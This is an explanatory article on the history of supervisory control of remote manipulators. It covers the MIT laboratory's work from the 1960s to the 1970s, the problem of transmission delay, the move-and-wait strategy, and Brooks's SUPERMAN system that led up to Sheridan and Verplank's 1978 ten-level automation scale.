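# Supervisory control and the 1978 ten-level scale of automation

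## What is supervisory control, and where did the ten levels come from?

Supervisory control is a way of running a machine in which a person gives a computer occasional instructions and checks the results, while the computer controls the machine from moment to moment. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it in the 1960s with mechanical arms on the Moon in mind, and in the 1970s applied it to arms that work on the sea floor. The ten levels of automation came from the undersea work, in a table that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) published in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The table lists ten ways to divide a single decision between a person and a computer, ordered by how much of the decision and its execution the computer handles.

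### Direct control and supervisory control

The machine at the far end is a teleoperator, which the MIT group defined in 1978 as a vehicle that a human operator controls to reach into remote or dangerous places. Under this definition, it also has sensors, and actuators (such as motors or hydraulic rams) for moving about or handling things.

Under the group's definition of supervisory control, the device must carry a computer as well as sensors and actuators. It must be able to make decisions and control itself, though only for short periods and under restricted conditions. A person must monitor it from a distance and intermittently either operate it directly or reprogram it. Supervisory control differs from direct (or manual) control mainly because the operator intervenes intermittently, rather than driving the remote machine continuously through movements or switch settings.

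For example, Thurston Brooks, a master's student at MIT in the late 1970s, wrote a short program for taking a nut off a bolt with a remote arm. Suppose the arm is on an undersea vehicle. Its hand has gripped the nut and given it half a turn, and the next step is to pull on the nut to see whether it has come free.

Under direct control, the operator pulls on a control arm at the surface. The signal goes straight to the remote arm, which pulls too. If the nut is still on its thread, the remote arm meets resistance and the force reading comes straight back, which on some systems the operator feels in the hand. The operator concludes that the nut needs another half turn, and makes it. Every half turn requires at least one command down and one reading up, and the remote arm does nothing useful while the operator thinks.

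Under supervisory control, the operator presses a button that means "take the nut off". A computer on the surface turns this into a coded instruction and sends it to a computer on the vehicle, which runs the program. In Brooks's version, the arm moved 300 counts (the system's units of position) in the direction that would remove the nut, and the computer compared the force with a limit of 100 that the operator had set beforehand. If the force was above the limit, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm moved back, let go and started again. If the force was below it, the nut was free and the program returned control to the operator. The vehicle doesn't have to send the force reading to the surface, because the operator only needs to know that the nut is off.

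In *Superman*, a 1979 report named after Brooks's system, Brooks and Sheridan described the same difference in general terms. Under supervisory control, the operator usually sends a compact code that the remote computer has to interpret, and the remote computer sends back only what the operator needs to supervise.

Direct control and supervisory control both depend on feedback loops, in which a sensor measures the result of an action and the measurement determines the next action. In direct control, the person is part of this loop. In supervisory control, the computer on the vehicle runs the fast loop, and the person works in a slower loop around it. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, called the computer on the operator's side "human-interactive" and the one on the machine's side "task-interactive".

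The term "supervisory" comes from the workplace, where a supervisor tells subordinates what to do and how, monitors them, and otherwise trusts them to do the work. Sheridan pointed out in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that the subordinate, human or machine, can be in the same room as the supervisor. This matters for the later history of the scale, because an idea that engineers developed for remote-controlled arms could apply just as well to a cockpit or a control room.

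Writers disagree about where supervisory control sits relative to other kinds of control. Niemeyer (2016), in the handbook chapter *Telerobotics*, puts it at one extreme, with direct control at the other. Brooks and Sheridan put it in the middle, between entirely manual and entirely automatic operation. They differ mostly because they consider different ranges of machines. The handbook chapter covers only robots that a person controls, so it leaves out fully independent ones. The MIT group treated the fully independent robot as the rival proposal and doubted that anyone could build one for unpredictable work. In Sheridan's words, "We automate what we understand and can predict," and the human supervisor is there for the rest.

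### From the hot cell to the sea floor

The main dates are these:

- **Late 1940s:** Raymond Goertz and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois build remote arms for handling radioactive material.
- **1967:** William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan publish their proposal for supervisory control of remote arms.
- **1978:** Sheridan and Verplank's undersea report includes the ten-level table.
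- **1992:** Sheridan's book *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* gives the levels in a shorter wording.
- **2000:** Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens publish a further wording.

Goertz needed a way for technicians to work on radioactive material inside a hot cell, a shielded room, without going in. In *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment*, Goertz began with geometry. An object can move in three directions and turn about three axes. Engineers call each of these six independent motions a degree of freedom. A general-purpose arm needs all six and must also grip, so Goertz counted seven basic movements.

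One of Argonne's early electric arms had a separate switch for each motion. It was good for carrying loads from place to place, but it was slow, and operators tended to work by trial and error. The twist control was particularly troublesome because, once the arm had swung round to the opposite side, the same movement turned the tongs the wrong way.

The remedy was to add a second arm for the operator to control. The operator moves this arm, the "master", and the working arm behind the shield, the "slave", copies it. Engineers historically called the device a master-slave manipulator. The connection works in both directions, so if the working arm pushes against something, the operator feels the push. Goertz cared a great deal about this feedback, and described manipulation as "a series of collisions with motions and forces mixed in". An arm that does not yield when it collides with things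 will damage them.

Goertz estimated that for most laboratory work within its reach and strength, the master-slave arm was about ten times as fast as the switch-operated one. It was still far slower than a hand. In measurements at the Aerospace Medical Laboratory, remote handling had taken roughly six to ten times as long as direct handling, and Goertz thought even this understated the difference, because the testers had chosen only jobs that the machine could do.

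Ferrell and Sheridan dated the start of this work to the early 1940s, and Sheridan later put it at about 1945. But Goertz joined Argonne only in 1947 and filed the patent for a master-slave manipulator in 1949, so the late 1940s is the safer date.

Those first arms had mechanical links of steel tape or cable, which kept the operator close to the wall. Electrical and hydraulic links soon replaced them, and closed-circuit television replaced the window. After that, as Sheridan noted, the operator could be any distance away. Space planners of the period were thinking about the Moon, which is far enough away to delay every signal. That delay led the MIT group to supervisory control.

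Ferrell and Sheridan presented the idea in *Supervisory control of manipulation* (1967) at a NASA conference on manual control. A NASA grant funded the work. That October, they described it to a wider engineering readership in IEEE Spectrum (1967). They argued first for using the method in space, but also recommended it for undersea, industrial and laboratory work, wherever central control or feedback is severely limited.

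The new idea grew directly out of the old machines. In its laboratory, the MIT group took a Model 8 master-slave manipulator, a Goertz design common in nuclear laboratories, fitted a stepping motor to each degree of freedom, and ran the motors from a small PDP-8 computer.

Whether MIT was first is less clear. MIT Sea Grant's *Telemanipulators for Underwater Tasks* (1976), a brief for companies in the marine industry, presents the laboratory's machine of the mid to late 1960s as the first "supervisory control manipulator". In 1967, however, Ferrell and Sheridan had credited James Reswick, Harry Mergler and their students at the Case Institute of Technology with the first computer-run manipulator supervised by an operator. That device let a person with quadriplegia handle tableware and other objects.

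### The people

Sheridan ran MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, where most of this work took place. He had trained as a mechanical engineer at Purdue University and took his doctorate at MIT in 1959, in a programme that combined engineering with psychology. In his *Fellow Profile* for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, he traced his interest to his time as an Air Force officer, when he was a test subject for centrifuge and ejection-seat rides. MIT News' *Sheridan appointed to Ford Professorship*, from 1995, gives his title as professor of engineering and applied psychology.

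Ferrell joined the laboratory in 1961, earned his doctorate in 1964 and studied how delayed feedback affects a person operating a remote arm. He and Sheridan wrote a textbook, *Man-Machine Systems* (1974).

Verplank came to MIT from Stanford in 1965. For his 1967 master's thesis, he worked on the controls for the computer-run Model 8 arm. The operator wore a small jointed copy of the arm on a shoulder harness, moved it to command the real arm, and used separate controls on the harness to set how the computer would interpret those movements. In 1977, during the undersea contract, he finished a doctorate under Sheridan on workload in manual control. He then stopped working on remote arms. SIGGRAPH's *Bill Verplank*, a 1991 conference biography, records seven years at Xerox evaluating and designing user interfaces for office systems.

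Sheridan supervised Brooks's thesis, which became the 1979 *Superman* report and supplied much of the experimental evidence on underwater supervisory control.

### The 1978 report

By the mid-1970s, better mechanical arms had a practical use under the sea. Brooks and Sheridan opened their report with the hydrogen bomb that the United States lost off Palomares, Spain, in 1966. The crewed submersible *Alvin* got tangled up beside the bomb and had to work free. After that, *Alvin* stayed at a distance while a remotely operated vehicle called CURV attached the lines and brought the bomb up. Within about ten years, the number of such vehicles grew from a handful to more than fifty.

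Oil companies also had reason to want mechanical arms that could do divers' work. The MIT Sea Grant brief cited a British figure of about ten deaths per thousand North Sea divers each year, 33 times the rate in coal mining. Arms could spare divers this risk, but they were clumsy. In comparative tests they took about four times as long as a diver overall, and up to thirty times as long to connect and disconnect close-fitting parts. On research submersibles such as *Alvin*, the operator worked the arm with switches, each of which opened the hydraulic valve for one degree of freedom. Supervisory control had shown promise in the laboratory, but hardly anyone had used it at sea.

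Undersea jobs vary too much for fixed automation, and in 1978 nobody knew how to build a robot that could do them alone. The MIT group therefore recommended adding a modest amount of computing to teleoperators and leaving planning and higher-level decisions to people, at least for the time being.

The US Navy funded the research behind the ten levels. The Naval Ocean Systems Center, a Navy laboratory that was developing a supervisory-controlled arm for a free-swimming submersible, recorded that the Office of Naval Research was sponsoring Sheridan's research on supervisory control of undersea teleoperators. The work ran from 15 March 1977 to 14 June 1978 under contract N00014-77-C-0256 and resulted in a 188-page technical report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution has a copy in its archive and dates it to 15 July 1978.

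Sheridan and Verplank described the report as a review. It covers all aspects of remotely controlling an underwater vehicle and its arms. They began with the vehicles and their tasks, mainly search, object recovery and manipulation, then considered how to analyse those tasks and the relative roles of human and computer. Long sections cover the hardware, from sensors and communication links to propulsion and the operator's control station, and the programming languages and algorithms then available for computer-aided arms. The later chapters review what experimenters had learned about people operating manipulators, discuss theoretical models of supervisory control, and list the research still to do.

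The ten levels take up one table in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report, which they wrote for a naval sponsor about mechanical arms on submersibles. The table sets out the choices open to a designer who has a person at one end of the cable and a computer at the other.

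## How did signal delay turn the operator into a supervisor?

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth who commands an arm there waits about 2.6 seconds to see it move. In practice the wait could be longer. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) put it at five to six seconds for a signal that went through a relay satellite. Undersea vehicles without a cable have to communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. A signal takes four seconds to reach a vehicle 6,000 metres away, and the reply takes another four.

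Delays of this length make direct control very difficult, even for skilled operators. NASA had this problem on a mission with Surveyor, its early lunar lander, and Sheridan considered that a vivid demonstration of the difficulty.

### Why continuous control fails

Suppose an operator on Earth wants to stop a robot arm on the Moon when its hand reaches a bolt. The hand is moving at 5 centimetres per second. The picture is 1.3 seconds old, so when it shows the hand at the bolt, the hand is already 6.5 centimetres past. The stop command takes another 1.3 seconds to arrive. By then the hand is 13 centimetres past the bolt, plus however far it moved while the operator was reacting. The operator sees the overshoot and reverses the hand, but the same delay applies, so it can overshoot on the other side.

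Whether these swings die out depends on how hard the operator corrects. In the simplest mathematical model, the operator moves the arm towards the target at a speed equal to the error on the screen multiplied by a constant, *k*. If *k* is 0.5 per second, an error of 10 centimetres makes the arm move at 5 centimetres per second. Without delay, the error shrinks smoothly whatever the value of *k*. With a round-trip delay of *d* seconds, the arm starts to swing once *k* × *d* passes about 0.37, and the swings grow once it passes about 1.57 (half of pi). For the swings to die out, *k* has to stay below about 0.6 per second for the Moon and about 0.2 per second for the 6,000-metre acoustic link, so the arm can only approach its target very slowly.

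The growing swings occurred at least once in the laboratory. In McCandlish's *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967), people used two knobs to move a block around a computer screen. One inexperienced operator's control became unstable when the delay was 3.2 seconds and the block also responded sluggishly to the knobs. The regular subjects also tried to steer continuously at first, but stopped after some practice.

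### Move-and-wait

Instead, operators made a movement, stopped, waited for the picture to catch up, and then made the next movement. This is the move-and-wait strategy. The operator has no feedback during each movement, which control engineers call moving "open loop". The feedback arrives during the pause, and because the arm is standing still, the delayed picture shows its current position. The operator can still overshoot, but each correction is based on the current error, so the overshoots don't compound.

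Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed people on a simple manipulation task with and without delay. They found that, in some circumstances, measurements unrelated to delay could predict how long the task would take with delay. Ferrell studied the question further in his doctoral thesis and in an article, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965).

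Ferrell's operators used what he called a "minimal manipulator", which could move in two directions and grasp. The position of the operator's control set the position of the hand. He gave them simple and complex tasks, some of which needed considerable accuracy. McCandlish credited Ferrell with discovering that remote manipulation was possible despite a transmission delay, contrary to what people had supposed. Most of the operators adopted move-and-wait spontaneously, and they used it so consistently that he could predict how long a delayed task would take from trials without delay.

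In simplified form, the prediction is:

*T* = *T*₀ + *N* × (*d* + *r*)

Here *T* is the completion time with delay, *T*₀ is the time without it, *N* is the number of times the operator stops to wait, *d* is the round-trip delay and *r* is the operator's reaction time once the picture arrives.

If a job takes 20 seconds without delay and needs ten waits, and the operator's reaction time is 0.4 seconds, the job takes 20 + 10 × 3 = 50 seconds on the Moon, where each wait lasts 3 seconds. Over the 6,000-metre acoustic link, each wait lasts 8.4 seconds and the job takes 104 seconds, more than five times as long as without delay. The arm moves for only about 20 of those seconds.

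The number of waits depends mostly on how precise the job is. Suppose each blind movement misses by at most a tenth of the distance it was meant to cover. From 30 centimetres away, the first movement gets the hand to within 3 centimetres of the target, the second to within 3 millimetres and the third to within 0.3 millimetres. A tolerance of 5 millimetres then takes two movements, and a tolerance of 1 millimetre takes three. Ferrell found that a simple statistical model correctly predicted how the number of movements rose with the difficulty of positioning in one dimension.

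Black tested whether the result from the two-direction gripper would hold for a working arm. He used an Argonne E-2, a master-slave manipulator with all six degrees of freedom, and switched off its force feedback. To delay the picture, he threaded one videotape through two recorders. The first recorded the camera's signal, and the second played it back 3.5 seconds later, after the tape had travelled 26.25 inches. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, for 360 trials in all, half of them with delay.

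All three students adopted move-and-wait, although nobody had told them to and they didn't know about the earlier studies. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. Black also timed each part of each task and found that delay consistently increased the share of time spent on final positioning. The students crossed open space in large, careless movements and then needed many small ones to line things up.

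The experiment also revealed a practical problem that the formula leaves out. The operator of a master-slave arm has to hold the control arm still during every wait, because any movement of it is a command. The control arm drifted even when Black's students steadied it with their free hand, and breathing alone was enough to spoil a careful alignment.

McCandlish's data allow a rough check on the formula over a wider range of delays. Three subjects, including McCandlish, put the block into a close-fitting hole with delays of 0, 3.2, 8 and 12.8 seconds. Their average times were about 85, 122, 180 and 259 seconds. Up to 8 seconds, each extra second of delay added about 12 seconds to the task, as the formula predicts for a dozen waits. Between 8 and 12.8 seconds, each extra second added more than 16. At the longest delay, two of the three subjects issued far more commands than they had without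 delay, and McCandlish suspected that irritation at the long waits was making them perform worse. The number of waits therefore varies somewhat with the delay, and the formula probably underestimates the task time when delays are very long.

### Delayed forces

Goertz had built his arms so that the operator could feel what they touched. Forces sent back from the Moon would arrive late, and Ferrell tried delayed force feedback in 1966. Sheridan later wrote that both theory and experiment had shown that it does not work if the force goes continuously to the hand operating the control.

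An operator using move-and-wait can disregard an old picture but can't easily disregard an old push, because the push moves the operator's hand. Suppose the remote hand touches a wall on the Moon. The control arm on Earth pushes the operator's hand back 1.3 seconds later, and that movement sends a command to retreat, which the remote hand follows after another 1.3 seconds. When the push disappears from the control arm, the operator is still pressing against the arm, so the operator's hand lurches forward and the remote hand hits the wall again.

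Sheridan thought there might be a partial solution. The control arm could push back briefly when the remote hand met a sudden or unusually large force, as long as the system reduced or cut off the operator's outgoing commands during the push. The operator would then return the control arm to where it had been.

Hill and Bliss avoided this problem differently in *A Computer Assisted Teleoperator Control Station With Tactile Feedback*. They covered a mechanical hand at Stanford Research Institute with touch sensors and connected these to air jets and tiny vibrators on the operator's hand. The operator could feel where the remote hand touched something, and even the shape of an object in its jaws, but the system did not push on the controls.

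Force feedback under delay was still a research problem half a century after Ferrell's experiment. Fu, van Paassen and colleagues studied how delay affects an operator's ability to judge the damping, mass and stiffness of whatever the remote device is handling in *Framework for Human Haptic Perception With Delayed Force Feedback* (2018). This problem is separate from instability, since an operator may keep the arm under control and still misjudge how soft a surface is.

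### Closing the loop at the far end

Move-and-wait makes delayed manipulation possible, but slow. Physics fixes the delay in the formula, and the reaction time is already short, so only the number of waits can be reduced much. The operator has to wait whenever the next movement depends on the result of the last one, because the operator is far away. If something beside the arm could check the result and decide what to do next, the signal wouldn't have to make the trip.

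Ferrell and Sheridan made this argument in 1967. They proposed that the person leave the immediate control loop and set subgoals from time to time for "an otherwise autonomous remote system of servos, hands, and a small computer". (A servo is a motor that uses its own feedback to reach and hold a commanded position.) The operator would become what they called a strategic planner. The remote computer would close the continuous loop and make the lower-level decisions.

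Their case rested partly on a difference between handling objects and steering a vehicle. A driver's controls act on the vehicle all the time, but a hand or tool has no effect on an object until contact, when the effect is suddenly large. The operator therefore has to control the tool first in order to control the object, and the task is hardest around the moment of contact.

They illustrated this with a nickel. Four subjects used a joystick to drive a plotter carriage that pushed the coin back and forth between two circles with a single point, two points on a swivel, or two points that couldn't turn. The subjects also moved a pointer between the circles with no coin. The pointer was the quickest and the single point the slowest, because the coin could slip off to either side. Making the carriage faster helped a lot with the pointer but didn't help with the more awkward pushers, and in and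 around the circles it made things worse. These trials had no delay, but their results fit Black's later finding that delay did most harm during final positioning, where contact matters most.

Touch sensors on the remote hand let a nearby computer respond to contact immediately. On the MIT group's computer-run arm, the operator could type a command such as "DISPLACE HAND LEFT UNTIL 40 OR TOUCH 2 OR 3". The hand would then move left until it had gone 40 units or one of two sensors touched something. Further lines told the computer what to do in each case. With a signal delay, the operator would wait once, at the end of the search, rather than after each of the many small movements that direct control would require.

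At the same conference, John Lyman and Amos Freedy (1967) proposed another way of sharing the work with a computer. *"Inhibitory" Control* described a manipulator that would learn the operator's usual patterns of movement and automatically continue with the most likely one. The operator would step in only to correct movements that were going wrong. Lyman and Freedy wanted to reduce the number of decisions an operator had to make, for artificial arms as well as remote ones. Ferrell and Sheridan contrasted this with their own plan, in which the person sets the goals in advance. The difference matters a lot for a distant arm, because a person watching for errors over a 2.6-second round trip will see many of them only after the arm has made them.

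In their IEEE Spectrum article of the same year, Ferrell and Sheridan gave a second reason for a remote unit that could make limited decisions of its own. The environment on the Moon would differ from the operator's, and the operator couldn't observe it directly, problems that faster signals wouldn't solve.

They also thought that supervisory control would help even without a delay. When an object starts to slip out of the jaws or an arm is about to hit something, the teleoperator may need to react faster than a distant human can, even one with an instant picture. Sheridan later restated this claim. It made supervisory control relevant to machines on cables, where signals arrive almost at once, and Brooks's undersea experiments would test it under those conditions.

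### The first tests

McCandlish's simulation was an early test of whether handing parts of a task to the computer would help. It ran on a PDP-1 at MIT and showed a flat scene with a pair of jaws, a block and a hole. The operator could drive the jaws with the knobs or switch on one of three automatic routines. The first grasped the block and lifted it, the second lowered it and searched for the hole, and the third set the block down and let go. Two of the subjects tried the routines with no delay and with a 12.8-second delay. McCandlish told them to use as few commands as possible, avoid errors and not hurry.

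These are the average results for each subject:

| Delay and method | Subject D.B.: time | Subject D.B.: commands | Subject K.C.: time | Subject K.C.: commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, direct control | 90 s | 20.0 | 91 s | 22.0 |
| No delay, all three routines | 140 s | 18.7 | 129 s | 17.1 |
| 12.8 s delay, direct control | 260 s, later 210 s | 32.2, later 30.3 | 230 s | 24.2 |
| 12.8 s delay, all three routines | 207 s | 20.5 | 286 s | 16.4 |

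Under delay, the routines clearly reduced the number of commands but did not clearly save time. D.B. was much faster with them than in his first set of direct trials, but when he returned to direct control after more practice, he was about as fast as he had been with the routines. K.C. was slower with them. Without delay, both subjects took about 50% longer with the routines and found this annoying.

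Ferrell and Sheridan presented the experiment more favourably. They reported the drop in commands and described it as an index of both time and the energy spent on sending signals. McCandlish's own timings don't support the claim about time.

Part of the explanation is that the routines were slow. They stopped the block before each new step, and the simulated block took a long time to settle. With no signal delay, the routines added roughly 40 to 50 seconds to the job, so with a delay of 12.8 seconds they had to save three or four waits to break even. McCandlish had expected the routines to remove many of the waits, but the subjects still tended to stop and check that a routine had worked before going on. They also wanted an occasional picture while it was running, to reassure themselves that it was doing the right thing.

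Both subjects nevertheless found the long-delay task much easier with the routines and seemed less strained. Once D.B. got used to the routines, he objected to working without them. The first benefit to appear was therefore relief for the operator, though the evidence came from two people doing one simple task, with routines that a better programmer could probably have speeded up.

Hill and Bliss got a far larger effect at Stanford Research Institute, with a real arm. The operator unscrewed a nut from a 16-millimetre bolt and dropped it into a small container about 40 centimetres away. Under direct control, he turned a separate knob for each joint. With computer assistance, he first moved the arm by hand to the container, to a test position just behind the nut, and to the nut itself, so that the computer could store these positions, and then started a program. As in Brooks's later version,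 the arm turned the nut, pulled to check whether it was free, and repeated both steps until it was. Here the arm checked by trying to reach the test position, and once the nut was free, it dropped the nut into the container.

With a delay of 2.6 seconds (rounded up to 3 in the summary), the program cut the time to less than a fifth. It also saved time with no delay, but not as much. The automatic part took the same time in both cases, because the program ran at the arm's end of the link and never had to wait for a signal.

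A comparison with McCandlish's experiment suggests that supervisory control helps most when one command replaces many movements. Unscrewing a nut under direct control means repeatedly opening the jaws, going back, gripping and turning, with a possible wait at each stage. One command to the program replaced all of these steps, whereas McCandlish's routines each replaced only a few movements and the operator had to steer in between. Hill and Bliss made the same point on a smaller scale with a sequence of three instructions: if the fingertip sensor closes, stop the arm and open the jaws. The sequence needed one trip through the delay when the instructions were sent together, but three when they were sent one at a time with a reply after each.

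The factor of five is more an encouraging demonstration than a measurement. One person, apparently Hill himself judging by the initials, did all the trials, and he did each version only twice. The task suited the method very well, and the times don't include writing the program. But the result is in the direction one would expect from the formula.

### Predicting instead of waiting

Another remedy leaves the operator in direct control and improves the display. A computer on the operator's side keeps a model of how the machine responds to commands. When the operator moves the joystick, the computer predicts where the machine should end up and immediately draws it there, on top of the delayed picture. Submarine designers had used such predictor displays, and NASA considered one for driving unmanned rovers on the Moon before it sent astronauts instead.

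In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank tried the idea on a simulated submersible, under the same Navy contract that produced the ten levels. The vehicle was about 1,500 metres away, so a signal took one second each way. Images took longer to send. Even a crude television image contained about 80,000 bits, and Verplank assumed that the acoustic link could carry only 10,000 bits per second, so each image took eight seconds to transmit. A command based on a picture therefore reached the vehicle at least ten seconds after the camera took that picture, or about eighteen seconds after if the operator sent the command just before the next picture arrived.

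McCandlish had found that an experienced operator could manage about as well with a still picture every few seconds as with short bursts of moving video. But his operators were moving a block, which stayed still whenever they stopped to wait. Verplank wanted his operator to keep a vehicle moving along a course.

The course followed two straight ridges across rough terrain, which the computer drew in perspective and updated every eight seconds. Without the predictor, the operator had to drive extremely slowly to keep track of a ridge, and needed about five minutes and 40 pictures to follow only one. With the predictor, which appeared as a small square moving over the terrain, the operator could drive almost continuously and finished both ridges in three minutes with 23 pictures.

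Verplank also found, to his surprise, that sending pictures less often could be better. When pictures arrived automatically every eight seconds, an operator who made a short move would look for the result in the next picture, but the camera had taken it too early to show the move. Having the operator request each picture removed this confusion. The operator drove quickly to where the predictor showed the vehicle should be, stopped, and waited ten seconds for a picture to confirm it. The course took about as long as before, with a half to a third as many pictures. This is move-and-wait again, but with much longer moves. In terms of Ferrell's formula, the predictor helps by reducing the number of waits, just as a remote program does.

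Verplank called the results "at best preliminary". The simulated vehicle responded perfectly to the joystick, stayed at a constant height and faced no currents, so the predictor's model was always right. At sea, the predicted position would drift away from the real one until the next picture or position fix came in.

The predictor can suffice when the operator's own commands determine nearly everything that will happen, as when a vehicle crosses open water or an arm moves through free space. Sheridan reported that the same technique worked for arms in the 1980s. A stick-figure arm, drawn over the delayed video, let operators move with more confidence and avoid several waits. The predictor is much less useful when the next step depends on something that can only be detected at the remote site. It can show where the hand will be after another half turn of a nut, but not whether the nut has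 come free. If an object slips, the operator will learn of it too late, however good the prediction. Those cases need sensors and a computer at the remote site.

The two remedies can work together. Verplank thought the most productive approach for undersea vehicles was probably to let the vehicle hold its own depth and heading, as some cabled ones already did, and to give the operator a better display for the rest.

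## Did supervisory control work better than manual control in the undersea research?

Supervisory control usually worked better than manual control, except when compared with the best manual arm. In MIT's main experiment, it was faster than switches or a joystick on all six undersea jobs. Compared with a master-slave arm without force feedback, it was faster on some jobs and slower on others. A master-slave arm with force feedback was generally slightly faster than supervisory control. The experiment was small and did not include signal delay, the condition in which supervisory control should help most.

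### Why the sea floor needed a partly automatic machine

Depth was the main reason to send a machine rather than people. Most offshore work took place on the continental shelves, which Brooks and Sheridan put at less than 8% of the ocean's area. A vehicle that could dive to 6,100 metres would reach 98% of the sea floor. Below about 100 metres, divers and submersible crews need elaborate equipment to stay safe for any length of time. One survey described 39 emergencies involving 22 submersibles.

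Brooks and Sheridan compared the cost of an hour on the bottom for a welding job by surface diving, saturation diving (in which divers live under pressure between shifts), crewed submersible and remote vehicle. Below about 40 metres, the remote vehicle was the cheapest per hour. But a diver worked about four times as fast as a mechanical arm, so the vehicle saved money only if an hour with it cost less than a quarter as much as an hour with a diver. A faster arm would save money on more jobs and at shallower depths.

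A crewed submersible had fewer advantages over a remote one than one might expect. The crew can't touch or hear anything outside except through equipment that passes through the hull, so they contribute mainly by looking at the scene. By the late 1970s, television cameras could work in less light than the human eye needs, and sonic imaging could show objects in water too murky for cameras or eyes. An operator on the surface could look at the same pictures, and a vehicle without a crew needed no pressure hull or life support for them. The crew still had better depth perception at close range and a wider view.

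A remote vehicle needs a link to the surface, though, and a long cable is heavy and drags in the water. An acoustic link needs no cable but carries little information. Brooks and Sheridan estimated its capacity at 30,000 bits per second, a tenth of a coaxial cable's and a hundredth of an optical fibre's. Verplank noted that uncrewed submersibles without cables could so far only follow simple programmed paths or head for a target. Supervisory control suits a low-capacity link because the commands are short. It also helps when the link fails or the water turns cloudy, since a vehicle with a computer can continue the job, stop, or return to the surface.

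Many undersea jobs varied too much for fixed automation, and nobody had a fully autonomous robot, so the MIT group settled on adding a small computer to a teleoperator. Undersea breakdowns are expensive, which favoured this conservative design, and computers were getting smaller and cheaper. The group expected computers to take over more of the operator's functions in time, but thought this would make the remaining ones more important.

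Brooks and Sheridan summarised the argument in a chart that they adapted from Sheridan and Verplank's report. One axis runs from entirely manual to entirely automatic control, and the other shows how unpredictable the task is, which they called its "entropy". A factory machine that repeats one movement can be entirely automatic because its task is fully specified in advance. A person can deal with a task that nobody has specified, but nobody could build an entirely automatic machine that handled unpredictable tasks.

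The chart is a sketch with no measurements behind it, but it suggests a way to design a system. Many tasks have a predictable part and an unpredictable part. Nobody can say in advance where a nut will be on a wreck or a wellhead, but the movements that remove it are always much the same. The operator can therefore find the nut and leave the computer to unscrew it.

### Teaching the arm a task

Brooks built SUPERMAN, a system for "supervisory manipulation", on this principle. It used an Argonne E2 master-slave manipulator and a minicomputer with 64 kilobytes of memory. The operator had a box of buttons with a dial, a keyboard, a joystick, the control arm and a screen that listed the program.

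The system had six states. In STANDBY, the operator drove the arm manually or started a program. The operator used DEFINE to teach a new program and EDIT to change its lines from the keyboard. In EXECUTE, the computer ran the program. STOP halted the arm, and TAKEOVER returned it to manual control in the middle of a program.

The operator did much of the teaching by demonstration, driving the arm to a position and pressing a button to record it. Another button recorded a point that the arm should pass through without stopping, and a third recorded a whole movement by sampling it ten times a second. Other buttons were for opening the jaws, gripping with a chosen force, or moving the arm a set distance in one direction. The operator could also have the computer test a force and jump to a different line of the program depending on the result. After trying the program one line at a time, the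 operator could save it under a button and run it with a single press.

A recording of this kind works only if everything stays in the same place relative to the arm. A tool rack on the vehicle does, so SUPERMAN could fetch a tool by repeating stored positions. Brooks and Sheridan called this an absolute task. Removing a nut is a relative task, because the nut can be anywhere and point in any direction.

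For relative tasks, the computer used the fact that the movements stay the same when measured from the hand's starting position. Suppose the hand holds a 20-centimetre wrench and starts to the left of the nut, pointing at it. A quarter turn anticlockwise takes the hand directly below the nut. From where it started, the hand has moved 20 centimetres forward and 20 centimetres to its own right. If the hand instead starts above the nut, pointing down at it, the same turn takes it to the left of the nut. It has moved in a different direction across the room, but again 20 centimetres forward and 20 centimetres to its own right.

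In three dimensions, the computer describes each hand position with a four-by-four table of numbers, or matrix, that gives both the hand's location and the way it points. If *H*₀ is the starting position during teaching and *H*ₖ is a later one, then *H*₀⁻¹ × *H*ₖ is the movement from one to the other as measured from the hand. When the operator puts the hand on a new nut, the computer reads the new starting position, *N*₀, from the arm's joints. It then calculates where the hand should go next:

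*N*ₖ = *N*₀ × *H*₀⁻¹ × *H*ₖ

Finally, it works out the joint angles that will put the hand there. If the arm can't reach one of the new positions, the computer cancels the program and tells the operator.

In Brooks and Sheridan's system, the operator found the nut on the screen and showed the computer where it was by placing the hand on it, so the computer didn't need vision. They thought computer vision was too complicated, unreliable and expensive, and would probably stay that way for many years.

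### The nut-removal program

The finished program had fourteen lines. In plain words, they are:

1. Treat the recorded positions as relative to wherever the hand starts.
2. Label 1: each attempt begins here.
3. Put the hand in its starting position on the nut.
4. Grip with a force of 200.
5. Turn the hand half a turn.
6. Pull 300 counts in the direction that would remove the nut.
7. Check the force in that direction. If it is above 100, carry out line 8. If not, skip to line 9.
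8. Go to label 2, because the nut is still on the bolt.
9. Go to label 3, because the nut is free.
10. Label 2: the nut is still on.
11. Move the hand back to where it was before the pull.
12. Open the jaws.
13. Go to label 1 and try again.
14. Label 3: the nut is off.

The operator entered line 3 by placing the hand on a nut and pressing a button, then entered line 5 by turning the hand and pressing the button again. When the program returns to label 1, line 3 also turns the open hand back to its original angle so that it can make another half turn.

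A second, shorter program moved the hand over a box, opened the jaws and moved away. The box was always in the same place, so this was an absolute task. The operator could join the two programs and save them under one button. Pressing it would make the arm unscrew a nut, drop it in the box and return to where the operator had left it.

The program can't distinguish a free nut from an empty hand. If the jaws slip off the nut, the pull meets no resistance and the computer goes to label 3. The operator has to notice the mistake on the screen. Brooks's program for putting a bolt in had more checks. It first turned the bolt once and stopped if the twisting force became too high, which meant the threads had crossed. Then it pulled on the bolt. If there was little resistance, the threads had not engaged. Otherwise it kept turning until the bolt was tight.

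The operator could interrupt a program by pulling on the manual control. With a master-slave arm, the control arm stays still while the computer moves the remote arm, so the two are in different positions when the operator takes over. If the remote arm immediately copied the control arm's position, it would jump. SUPERMAN therefore kept the difference between their positions at first, then gradually removed it.

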